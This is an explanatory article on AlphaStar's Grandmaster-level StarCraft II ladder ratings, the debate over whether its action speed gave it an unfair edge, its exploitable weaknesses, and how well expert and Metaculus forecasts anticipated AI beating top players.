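# AlphaStar's Battle.net rating and the performance of later StarCraft II agents

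## How highly was AlphaStar rated on Battle.net?

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built the computer program AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. In the summer of 2019, DeepMind let it play anonymously against people on Battle.net, the online service of the game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment. The final version earned ratings above those of about 99.8% of ranked players in Europe.

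In its usual competitive form, StarCraft II is a war game for two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to pay for buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both players act at the same time rather than in turns, and a game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of commands. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout to learn what their opponent is preparing. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies.

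The Battle.net ladder pairs players of similar skill and updates their ratings after each game. The rating, called MMR (Match Making Rating), works much like Elo in chess, in that the gap between two players' MMRs predicts how often each will win. MMR also sorts players into seven leagues, from Bronze up to Grandmaster. Grandmaster is limited to the best 200 players in each region (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*).

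Beating some professionals, reaching Grandmaster and beating the best players in the world are three different achievements. An early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals in private matches in December 2018. The ladder test measured whether AlphaStar could reach Grandmaster.

### Training

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes two stages of training. In the first, supervised learning, a neural network learned to predict what the human player did next in 971,000 recorded games by players with an MMR above 3,500 (the top 22%). DeepMind then refined it on 16,000 winning games by players with an MMR above 6,200.

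The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays games and adjusts itself according to whether it wins. An agent that practises only against itself can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors: it learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and forgets what it knew before. DeepMind's answer was a league, a growing pool of past and current agents. Twelve agents trained in it at once:

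- Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat everyone. Half their games were against past members of the league, chiefly the ones they had trouble beating.
- Three main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole pool.

Frozen copies of all twelve joined the league as training went on, almost 900 of them by the end.

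Human games still influenced training at this stage, because the agents were penalized for departing from what the supervised network would have done. In a smaller experiment without human data, the agent scored 149 on DeepMind's internal Elo scale, compared with 418 for the game's own "very easy" computer opponent and 1,540 for an agent that made full use of human data.

Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, for a total of 384 chips. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) estimated the cost at about $3.2 million at Google's public cloud prices, though DeepMind presumably did not pay those prices.

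### Ratings at three stages

DeepMind tested three snapshots of AlphaStar on the Battle.net ladder. AlphaStar Supervised had learned only by imitating humans, AlphaStar Mid had 27 days of league training, and AlphaStar Final had completed all 44 days.

Supervised, which learned by copying human players' moves, averaged 3,699 MMR over the three races, above 84% of players. This was just above the 3,500 minimum that DeepMind had set for the games it learned from, and far below the 6,200 minimum for the games used to refine it. Most of the remaining improvement came from league training. Mid reached the top 0.5%, and Final was rated more than 2,000 points above Supervised with every race.

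| Race | Supervised MMR | Final MMR | Final record | Ranked players below Final | Approximate place among 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 wins in 30 | 99.93% | 63rd |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 wins in 30 | 99.86% | 126th |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 wins in 30 | 99.76% | 216th |

The win records have to be read alongside the strength of the opponents. Daub (2019) counted about 52 wins in 60 games for each of the Mid accounts in *A new Star is born*, a student report from Heidelberg. That is a far better record than Final's 61 wins in 90 games, but Mid started on unranked accounts and played weaker opponents as it climbed, while Final started at roughly Mid's level and faced strong opponents from its first game.

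### A blind test that players saw through

In July 2019 Blizzard gave European players a button to opt in to games against AlphaStar, and most did. According to Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, AlphaStar would meet opponents under the normal matchmaking rules, wins and losses would count towards everyone's MMR, and AlphaStar would not learn from the games. It would play anonymously because DeepMind wanted to test it against people's usual mix of strategies.

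Blizzard had changed the ladder's maps a few weeks earlier. Instead of retraining the agents, DeepMind had them play only on the four of the seven maps that had been kept. Human players may also rule out up to three maps, which limits the advantage this gave AlphaStar. The agents played under limits on their action rate and saw the game through a camera view.

AlphaStar played anonymously at first, but after 50 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. The replays showed commands that a human could hardly have given. Daub lists further clues. The account names consisted entirely of capital I's and small l's, which players read as 31, 32 and 33 in binary. Each account played one race, and none used control groups, the hotkeys with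 which practically every good player selects sets of units.

DeepMind stopped the Mid test while the rating was still rising, so its placement in the top 0.5% may understate what Mid could do. For Final, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and gave each a starting MMR drawn at random from the estimates for Mid. This helped hide the program, but no single account's Battle.net rating reflected all the games, so Vinyals and colleagues calculated Final's ratings themselves.

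### From thirty games to a rating

Blizzard supplied the probability model behind MMR. For AlphaStar with rating r, against an opponent with rating rᵢ, it is

P(AlphaStar wins) = Φ( (r − rᵢ) / (400 √(2 + u² + uᵢ²)) ) ≈ Φ( (r − rᵢ) / 568 )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, which turns any rating gap into a probability. u and uᵢ are the uncertainties that Battle.net assigns to the two ratings. When both are at their minimum of 0.1, the divisor is 568. Two players with equal ratings each win half their games, and a player 568 points ahead wins about 84%.

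Given the opponents' known ratings, each candidate value of r implies a probability for each of the thirty actual results. The rating in the table is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the value of r that makes the product of those probabilities largest. It depends on the opponents' ratings as well as the number of wins. The Terran and Zerg agents both won 18 of 30 games, but Terran was rated 6,048 and Zerg only 5,835 because the Terran agent had, on the whole, faced stronger players.

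DeepMind checked the method on the 200 latest ladder games of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised the project and co-authored the paper. The calculation gave him a rating of 6,334, compared with an average of 6,336 reported by Battle.net. Protoss AlphaStar, at 6,275, is 59 points below his calculated rating. Dividing −59 by 568 gives −0.10, and Φ(−0.10) is about 0.46, so under the model AlphaStar's predicted win rate against him is about 46%. The predicted rate is about 31% with Terran and 19% with Zerg.

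The TLO check supports the formula, but thirty games is a small sample. The same model gives a rough error bar (calculated here, not in the paper). Eighteen wins in 30 is a win rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 78%. If all thirty opponents had had the same rating, 60% would put AlphaStar about 145 points above them, and the interval would run from 110 points below them to 430 above, which is very roughly 250 points either side of the estimate. Terran AlphaStar could then belong anywhere between 5,800 and 6,300, and Zerg AlphaStar between 5,600 and 6,100, so the test is only weak evidence of which was better. Protoss has a wider margin of error, about 300 points, but its lead over Zerg is large enough that it is probably real.

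All this assumes that the games were independent and that AlphaStar was equally strong in each. The second assumption is safer for a frozen program than for a person. The paper also finds that AlphaStar's actual win rates at different rating gaps closely match the model's predictions, as those of strong human players do.

### What 99.8% amounts to

DeepMind reported in its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), that the system ranked "above 99.8% of active players". Its percentiles for the three races average 99.85, though the Zerg figure, 99.76, reaches 99.8 only when rounded. Active players were those who had played enough in the preceding months to have a league placement on the European server, about 90,000 people, most of them amateurs.

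Among about 90,000 players, the 200 Grandmaster places make up the top 0.22%. Protoss and Terran AlphaStar, at roughly 63rd and 126th, fall within that group. Zerg AlphaStar, at 216th, falls just outside it, but the player count is approximate enough to account for the difference. Vinyals and colleagues count all three as Grandmaster level.

The error bars matter more than the rounding. Interpolating between the percentiles the paper gives for a number of ratings puts Terran between about 55th and 240th place, and Zerg between about 115th and 400th. The claim that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster is solid for Protoss and likely true for Terran, but closer to even odds for Zerg.

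None of the places shows how far away the very top was. Ratings spread out up there: on the paper's figures, moving from 216th place to about 36th takes another 665 points, to an MMR of 6,500. TLO is the only professional for whom the paper gives a rating, and he was not one of the world's best. MaNa, the other professional who lost to AlphaStar in December 2018, ranked above him, according to Korzekwa. The paper's chart of Grandmaster ratings has a scale that ends at 7,000. Against a hypothetical player of that strength, the formula gives Protoss AlphaStar about one win in ten, Terran one in twenty and Zerg one in fifty. (Only European opponents count for this purpose. Each region's players are rated against one another, and the same MMR means different things in Europe and Korea.)

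People who followed the games rated AlphaStar about the same. The computer scientist Dave Churchill, who works on StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that it was the strongest AI system for any StarCraft game so far, but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". AlphaStar did face the very best players on the ladder. Dexerto's *Google AI better than 99% of StarCraft 2 players* mentions replays of games against Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, who played a newer version in exhibition games soon afterwards. But the forum writer orthonormal wrote in *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019) that in the ladder games AlphaStar "practically never took a game against the top few players". Gizmodo credited AlphaStar with the third achievement by calling it a bot "capable of defeating the world's best players", though the ladder results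 supported only the second.

### Odd mistakes and prepared opponents

The replays contain some strange play for a Grandmaster. Korzekwa, writing in September 2019, describes suspected AlphaStar accounts that trapped themselves in their own base with buildings, crowded their army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy unit, and stuck with a plan that was clearly failing. One of them flew workers into the Dutch commentator Lowko's base to fight, and lost the game.

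The best-known case is in orthonormal's post. AlphaStar, playing Terran, had trapped its new units by surrounding them with its own factories. It could have freed them by moving a factory, since Terran factories can fly. Instead, it destroyed one and started to rebuild it before the units had left.

That replay is from AlphaStar Mid, and the accounts that players had identified were also Mid's, so some of these stories may concern faults that 17 more days of training reduced, though not all the faults went away. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, TLO described the many mistakes he had seen, such as AlphaStar blowing up its own units with an area attack. In DeepMind's own announcement, MaNa praised the games but added that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

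The rating already accounts for blunders like these, since AlphaStar Final won two thirds of its games despite any damage it did to its own army. The rating may not fully reflect weaknesses that an opponent can deliberately target, and players found several. Daub says AlphaStar was weak against flying units, which many ground units cannot shoot at, and against the Nydus rush, in which a Zerg player tunnels an army into the enemy base. In the forum thread *Blog post : deepmind.com* (2019), one player lists gaps in AlphaStar's defensive walls, poor answers to air armies and a weak late game, all of which could be exploited by people "who know what they are up against". *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, a later study of the code and replays, also lists scouting and reasoning among AlphaStar's limitations.

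Orthonormal's explanation is that playing Zerg well depends on scouting and reacting, which the league never learned to do properly. Its Zerg agents settled for early attacks, so the Terran and Protoss agents never practised against a patient Zerg player and should do worse against human Zerg players. AlphaStar Final's results give little support to that prediction, but there are too few games to refute it. Protoss won 10 of its 12 games against Zerg players. Terran won 10 of 15, which gave it about the same rating against Zerg players as against Protoss players.

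Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Most ladder opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and could not prepare, whereas a professional can study a known rival's games before a match. AlphaStar could not adapt to its opponents in return, because it did not learn from its ladder games. DeepMind had some evidence of robustness, since the main agents improved during training against 17 strategies that were not part of the league. But those opponents were also programs, each trained to follow a fixed plan, rather than people looking for weaknesses.

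Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, whose group built the leading poker programs, told Gizmodo that AlphaStar was "likely exploitable". AlphaStar Final's rating is based on 90 games, and Sandholm proposed letting humans, as a group, knowingly practise against AlphaStar for tens of thousands. His own two-player poker program, Libratus, had a similar trial, in which top professionals failed to beat it over 120,000 hands.

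## Did AlphaStar win by being faster than humans?

Speed probably contributed a good deal to AlphaStar's wins against professionals in December 2018. It explains much less of the 2019 Grandmaster ratings, because by then DeepMind had tightened the limits on how often AlphaStar could act and narrowed its view of the map.

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), the number of commands they issue, including redundant ones. Professionals average several hundred. Speed matters most in battle, where a player who controls units individually, pulling back damaged ones and concentrating fire on the weakest enemies, can beat a larger army. Players call this micro, and it is the easiest part of the game for a computer. As Korzekwa notes, simple StarCraft II bots could control dozens of units individually years before AlphaStar. Those bots still lost to skilled humans, so speed without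 strategy was not enough to beat them.

### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 a week later, in private matches that DeepMind kept secret until 24 January 2019. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. TLO was at a disadvantage because he plays Zerg professionally, though he still played Protoss at Grandmaster level. MaNa was playing his usual race, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

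TLO and MaNa each faced a different agent in every game, so neither could apply what he had learned about one opponent to the next game. MaNa's opponents had also trained for longer than TLO's, and by Korzekwa's count they won 94% of their training games against TLO's opponents.

These agents saw the whole map at once, except for areas that needed scouting, while a human sees one screen at a time and has to keep moving the view. For the January broadcast, DeepMind entered a new version with a camera interface, so it had to move a screen-sized view around the map as humans do. MaNa beat it live. He kept flying a transport with a few heavy units in and out of AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar marched its whole army back and forth in response instead of sending part of it.

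The loss doesn't prove that the whole-map view won the earlier games, because the new version had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training both contributed to the loss. He also can't rule out that all the agents had flaws like this one and MaNa needed a few games to find them.

### DeepMind's case

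Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the project, gave the December speed limits in answers to players' questions. AlphaStar could act at no more than 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over fifteen, 320 over thirty and 300 over a minute, and the system dropped any commands beyond that. He said these values came from human statistics. The five-second limit allowed 50 commands, and AlphaStar could give all 50 in the first second.

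DeepMind put AlphaStar's average at 277 APM, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and its average reaction time at 350 milliseconds. It had also trained two further agents, one with the camera interface and one without, and the camera version was almost as strong on an internal leaderboard. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions, rather than through "superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface".

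The evidence was too weak for such a firm conclusion. The leaderboard rated the agents against other programs, and the comparison tested the effect of the camera, not speed. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's average was so high because his rapid-fire hotkeys and key bindings inflated the count, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

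### Bursts and spam

Critics had complained about those bursts. Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose analysis Boing Boing quoted, wrote that AlphaStar had played "with superhuman speed and precision", and that DeepMind most likely knew its restrictions had failed. Humans issue many redundant commands, especially in the first minutes, when there is little to do. AlphaStar could act slowly while it built its base, then use its allowance in a few seconds of battle, when precise commands mattered most, and its average APM would still look modest.

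Pietikäinen compared AlphaStar with Serral, whom he considered the fastest player in the world. According to the columnist Shamus's summary in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* (2019), the two had roughly the same average effective actions per minute (EPM), which excludes redundant commands. In battle, however, AlphaStar could reach two or three times Serral's rate.

Much of the argument was about one fight in the fourth game against MaNa. His army was built around Immortals, heavy units that normally crush Stalkers, which are lighter but can teleport short distances. AlphaStar attacked with Stalkers from three sides at once, controlled all three groups precisely, and won. Its measured actions per minute (APM) reached about 1,500, although the counter includes some commands more than once. Speed was only part of the advantage, because the three groups did not fit on one screen and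 a human would have had to keep switching between them. MaNa said afterwards that unit control was the best part of AlphaStar's game. He attributed its wins to mechanics, since the games had contained few crucial decisions.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of contests between humans and game-playing programs, also identifies unit control as the main criticism of AlphaStar. It mentions the reply that, if the research is meant to yield methods for real-world problems, it is good for an agent to find its own advantages and build a strategy on them. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it presupposes that AlphaStar had an advantage in control.

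Pietikäinen also suspected that the limit was so loose because of spam clicking, the human habit of giving the same command over and over. AlphaStar had first learned by imitating humans, so it would have picked up the habit. Under a strict limit, spam clicks would have used up its allowed actions and left too few for real control. DeepMind would then have had to raise the limit, and AlphaStar would have learned to use the extra actions for superhuman bursts.

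This is still conjecture, though some of what Vinyals told players fits it. He confirmed that imitation made the agents spam commands and said that early agents trained at very low APM did not micro at all. But a few months later DeepMind trained AlphaStar to Grandmaster level under tighter limits, so the habit cannot have been as hard to overcome as Pietikäinen supposed.

### Measuring speed in combat

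Korzekwa checked the replays. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270, and their highest five-second rates were 495 and 615. MaNa was faster by both measures, but he reached his peak early in the game, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while moving units into position, killing MaNa's most vulnerable units and lifting others into the air to disable them.

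Human bursts of high APM can be less impressive than they look, even when the commands are useful. In one ten-second stretch at 600 APM, Serral was ordering large numbers of new units, which a player can do by holding down a key. When Korzekwa tried spamming commands in a game against a built-in bot, his average rose from 50 APM to 130, but he played about as well as before.

He therefore tried to measure combat separately. He asked StarCraft players online to name exceptionally fast professionals and found 15 usable tournament replays of them. For each player, he noted the game's three highest five-second peaks and a few stretches of fighting, and judged by eye which were mainly combat.

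Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM). In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350. Some combat peaks were higher, but they included commands for other tasks, such as training new units, and no human could be confidently credited with more than 400 to 450 APM in fighting alone. One player won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every win over MaNa, and on six occasions it averaged more than 500 for over five seconds.

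Korzekwa acknowledges weaknesses in this method. He is not an expert player, and he used his own judgement to separate combat from everything else. His software could misplace events by a few seconds, a serious error when the windows are only five seconds long. On the other hand, choosing players for their speed should have favoured the humans. He also describes AlphaStar's combat commands as free of spam, which is hard to reconcile with Vinyals's remark that the agents often repeated move commands. Part of the gap may therefore come from AlphaStar's repeated commands.

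He concludes that AlphaStar "probably" won through speed, and that the question is harder to settle than many critics thought. He is more confident that the speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. Confirming that AlphaStar won through speed would require a rematch against a slower version, because an agent can partly make up for lost speed with better strategy.

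### Tighter limits on the ladder

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard of fairness for real-time games between humans and computers, and Canaan and colleagues argue that no completely fair comparison is possible. For the 2019 ladder games, DeepMind worked out new conditions with professional players and Blizzard, and TLO approved them.

AlphaStar could now take at most 22 actions in five seconds, not counting duplicates. The December limit was 50, though actions may have been counted slightly differently then. DeepMind explains in a footnote that one action combines a choice of units, a command and a target, and that the game can count it as up to three. The game could therefore still show up to 792 APM under the new limit. Camera moves also counted toward the limit, although the game excludes them from APM.

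AlphaStar now had to use the camera interface, and it received little information about enemy units outside its view beyond their positions. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction with agents trained only by imitation. Such an agent beat the game's built-in "elite" bot in 96% of games without the restriction and 87% with it. The whole-map view evidently helped, but the bot plays only at about Gold league level, so the test cannot show how much the view helped against MaNa.

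AlphaStar also reacted more slowly on average than it had in December, taking about 480 milliseconds instead of 350. About 110 of those milliseconds passed between its observing the game and its command taking effect. The other 370 were the average gap between observations, which AlphaStar scheduled in advance. When something happened just before a scheduled observation, it could respond in little more than 110 milliseconds, while Canaan and colleagues describe 200 as comparable to a human reaction time.

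### Human and AlphaStar speeds compared

Vinyals and colleagues report speeds for AlphaStar Final and human players on Battle.net. The 99.9th percentile is the rate a player exceeds in only one measurement in a thousand.

| Race | Player | Average APM | Average EPM | 99.9th-percentile APM | 99.9th-percentile EPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 554 | 487 |
| Terran | Humans | 260 | 174 | 789 | 671 |
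| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 537 | 503 |
| Protoss | Humans | 234 | 165 | 907 | 739 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 823 | 655 |
| Zerg | Humans | 317 | 205 | 1,663 | 1,259 |

The critics were right that redundant actions inflate human APM. About a third of human actions were redundant, compared with roughly a tenth of AlphaStar's as Terran and Protoss and a fifth as Zerg. AlphaStar therefore had a lower average APM than humans with every race, but a slightly higher average EPM. Its 99.9th-percentile EPM was still well below that of humans, at about half the human figure for Zerg and about 70% for the other two races.

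These figures are much better evidence than the averages DeepMind gave in January, but they do not separate combat from the rest of the game. EPM also seems to include commands that a player repeats by holding down a key. The highest human figure for Zerg was 4,166 EPM, or about 70 effective actions a second, which nobody can do with separate keystrokes. The human peaks may therefore exaggerate how fast people can fight. Korzekwa informally reviewed replays from suspected AlphaStar accounts in 2019. He found no peaks above 380 APM, and the highest ones were not in combat. The paper's peaks are higher, perhaps because they were measured over shorter windows.

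### Training with different speed limits

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different action limits and rated each on their internal Elo scale over 11,000 games.

| Action limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on AlphaStar's actions made almost no difference to its rating. Cutting the limit to a quarter lowered the rating by 121 points, enough for the agent with the normal limit to win about 60% of games against the slower one. Surprisingly, removing the limit also lowered the rating, by 148 points. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent that can take more actions may focus on refining micro instead of learning a variety of strategies.

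The result counts against the idea that AlphaStar's strength on the ladder came from speed alone, since an agent with half the allowance did just as well. It does not establish how human-like AlphaStar's play was. The agents trained only on Protoss-versus-Protoss games on one map, for about two or three days judging by the paper's stated processing speed, compared with 44 days for AlphaStar Final. With more time, the unlimited agent might have learned good strategy as well as superhuman micro. The ratings also come from games against other programs, so they do not measure how much extra speed helps against people. The experiment varied only the number of commands, so an agent with half the usual allowance still gave each one with a computer's precision.

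### Advantages that remained

AlphaStar did not use a mouse. To attack an enemy unit, it specified that unit in the command, so it could not misclick on another one in a crowded battle. It targeted points on the ground less exactly, choosing them from a grid of 256 by 256 squares. This made it less accurate than a human within the camera view and more accurate outside it.

AlphaStar could also select any set of its units anywhere on the map in one action. Humans have to draw a box around units on the screen or assign them to a hotkey beforehand.

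AlphaStar also received a list of up to 512 units and other objects, with exact values for properties such as health and energy, so it did not have to read a screen. Vinyals and colleagues note that the list included things a human has to remember or infer, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, the time until a unit can attack again, and units hidden behind other units.

According to the paper, AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its freer targeting and selection, because it had learned from human play. The evidence is a statement by TLO, who wrote that AlphaStar's control was "excellent and precise" but did not feel superhuman, and that with the camera it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once. TLO was well placed to judge, but he had advised DeepMind on the limits and co-authored the paper. Players without those ties were less convinced. Scientific American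 reports that even after DeepMind had tightened the limits, AlphaStar Mid gave itself away partly through inhuman-looking commands. The players probably noticed its precision, since its rate of commands was by then within the human range.

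## How accurate were the forecasts?

Forecasters did fairly well at predicting when an AI would beat a professional StarCraft II player, which happened about six months before the middle estimate on one forecasting site. Experts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to beat the best players by about 2021, but no public system had done so under the forecast's conditions by early 2023. None of the main forecasts were about reaching Grandmaster, so AlphaStar's ladder rating doesn't show whether any of them were right.

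### What the experts predicted in 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones. The StarCraft II milestone required an AI to beat the best human players in at least half of its games, given only a video of the screen. It counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system within a year if it chose to, even if none had.

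The median answers were two years for a 10% chance, five years for 50% and ten years for 90%. Each milestone went to a random subset of at least 24 respondents, so these medians may be based on few answers.

Korzekwa gives the year as 2021, which is five years from 2016. Alexander's essay on the surveys, *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives 2020. This is probably a slip, because he converts the five-year medians for other milestones, such as sorting long lists, to 2021.

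Korzekwa wrote in September 2019 that the forecast had not yet resolved because AlphaStar did not play from video. He still considered 2021 reasonable, because he had heard from people who knew more about machine learning that playing from the screen was not out of reach.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for a lab to build each system, so he compared the results with the experts' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He counted a milestone as feasible only if someone had publicly achieved it.

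He first counted StarCraft as met, but changed it to unmet within days, after a reader questioned this. "The best human players" could mean professionals in general, and AlphaStar had beaten two of them. He decided the phrase should mean the very best, and AlphaStar's games against Serral in November 2019 did not convince him that it had reached that level.

Those were exhibition games, and accounts of them differ. Levermore's understanding was that AlphaStar won two thirds of them while Serral played under heavy restrictions. Even without the restrictions, that score would be weak evidence of AlphaStar's strength. If there were three games, an agent that normally beat Serral only 30% of the time would still win at least two of them about one time in five. The restrictions weaken the evidence further, and in any case AlphaStar was not playing from video. Levermore also credited AlphaStar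 with a top-20 rating, although its best ladder result put it at roughly 63rd in Europe.

His change of mind did not affect the experts' overall score. Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. He took the experts' StarCraft forecast as 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met.

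The overall score did rise, to 0.21 from 0.19 in the earlier version, AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. The rise came from Levermore's other revised verdict, on whether AI could explain its moves in a game, which he changed from unmet to met. The experts had given this only about a 10% chance, so its squared error went from 0.01 to 0.81, enough to add 0.025 to an average over 32 milestones.

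Judging a 50% forecast requires a group of similar forecasts, since one event can't show whether it was good. The experts gave seven milestones probabilities between 50% and 89%. Three had happened, and the four that had not were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. Levermore concluded that AI had advanced more slowly than forecast in games and robotics, and faster than forecast in text and coding.

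His rule is stricter than the question. If no lab tries to build a StarCraft agent that plays from video, he counts the milestone as unmet, even if several labs could build one within a year. This difference matters more over time because interest in a game can fade while the technology improves. The experts gave the milestone a 90% chance within ten years, a period that ended in 2026.

### Did the experts just repeat themselves?

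Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents. The median date for StarCraft moved to about 2025.

Alexander suspects that many experts haven't worked out when a milestone will arrive and instead pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. They might say "six years" for a problem that sounds hard but not hopeless, whether they are asked in 2016 or in 2022. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away.

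His best evidence is the 2022 respondents' forecasts for milestones that AI had already met or nearly met. They expected that in 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

The median forecast date moved by three years between the two surveys. Every date would have moved by six years if experts had given the same number of years until each milestone in both surveys, and by none if they had kept their original dates. Alexander puts the shift for StarCraft at five years, but it is four when the 2016 survey's date is corrected to 2021.

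Even a careful forecaster who held the 2016 median view would have moved the date later. That view gave a 50% chance of success by year five and 90% by year ten. If the probability rose steadily in between, the chance by year six was 58%. If the milestone was still unmet then, the new median would fall where half of the remaining 42% had accumulated, about 8.6 years after 2016, or around 2025, which is the date the 2022 respondents gave.

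*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a third survey, from October 2023, with 2,778 respondents and about 250 answers per task. Expected dates for the 32 repeated tasks came forward by a year on average, but the 2023 respondents put StarCraft about half a year further away than the 2022 respondents had. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), with an interval from 1.8 years further away to 0.9 years nearer.

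The paper shows the 2023 date for StarCraft only as a point on a chart. The chart lists tasks in order of expected date, and StarCraft comes just before building a payment-processing website, which respondents gave at least even odds by 2028, so the date for StarCraft is 2028 or earlier. This date combines two ways of asking the question, one of which tends to produce later answers. The half-year comparison uses only one of them, so it is a better guide to the change.

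The table compares the StarCraft answers with the two explanations. The 2023 figure is a rough estimate, calculated as the 2022 median plus the half-year difference.

| Survey | Years ahead, as answered | If experts repeated "five years" | If they updated the 2016 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2022 | 3 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | about 3.5 | 5 | 2.1 |

The 2022 answer fits updating much better than repetition. The 2023 answer falls between what the two would predict, and its uncertainty range, roughly two to five years, nearly covers both. The StarCraft forecasts therefore give Alexander's theory little support, but they can't refute it. The surveys also reached mostly different people (only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016), so the median could change without anyone changing their mind.

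### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, had separate questions about beating a professional and beating one of the very best.

The recorded median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional* was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020. The question resolved as 24 January 2019, when DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa, six and a half months before the median and five days before the middle half began.

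This is a respectable result, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see a quarter of outcomes fall before the middle half of their forecast. The 258 forecasters also earned a positive baseline score, so they did better than if they had spread their probability evenly over the possible dates. The result is more impressive if they made the forecast early, because an error of six months is much better in a prediction made two years ahead than in one made in the final weeks.

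On 17 November 2019, the user SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 asked *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* Serral had played AlphaStar earlier that month, but those games did not settle the question. It closed on 30 November 2023, and the event was judged not to have happened by then. The final forecast, from 154 forecasters, also put the date after 30 November 2023, but this was easy to predict near the deadline and is little evidence of what they expected in 2019.

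An AI beat a professional slightly sooner than Metaculus forecasters expected, but almost five years later the site had still not recorded a win over a top-10 player. Anyone who counted AlphaStar's 2018 wins as victories over the world's best would have considered the top-10 question settled before it was asked. As with the expert surveys, the lack of a recorded win shows only that nobody achieved one publicly, and labs may not have been trying.

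### Expectations after the announcement

Korzekwa ran an informal survey in early 2019, soon after DeepMind announced the wins. He asked his Facebook friends, his colleagues at AI Impacts and members of an effective altruism group, and received 20 usable replies. Eight people said they had expected an agent of AlphaStar's level at about that time, seven had expected it later and one earlier. The other four had no prior expectation. The average expected date, weighted by expertise, was about nine months too late.

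People gave these answers after the event, when it is easy to misremember having predicted it. Korzekwa also thinks that some had probably shortened their forecasts in 2016, when they learned that DeepMind was working on the game. On average, respondents rated their knowledge of both StarCraft II and AI at just under five out of ten.

Their forecast for the next step is more useful, because they could not know the answer. Korzekwa asked when an agent would be clearly better than the best humans while seeing only the screen's pixels and playing at human speed. The median answer was two years, or early 2021, and the expertise-weighted average was a little under four years. By Levermore's count, nobody had publicly met even the easier 2016 milestone by February 2023, so the two-year forecast was too optimistic. Korzekwa warns that he did not word the questions carefully enough to support strong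 conclusions.

### How long AI took to catch up

AI Impacts has also estimated that StarCraft programs took about 21 years, from 1998 to 2018, to cross the range of human skill (Korzekwa, 2020).

The starting point is uncertain because it rests on private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots. They thought it had been possible since 1998 to write a bot that could beat a player who had just learned the game. The starting point also refers to the original StarCraft, while the end point is AlphaStar's win over MaNa in StarCraft II.

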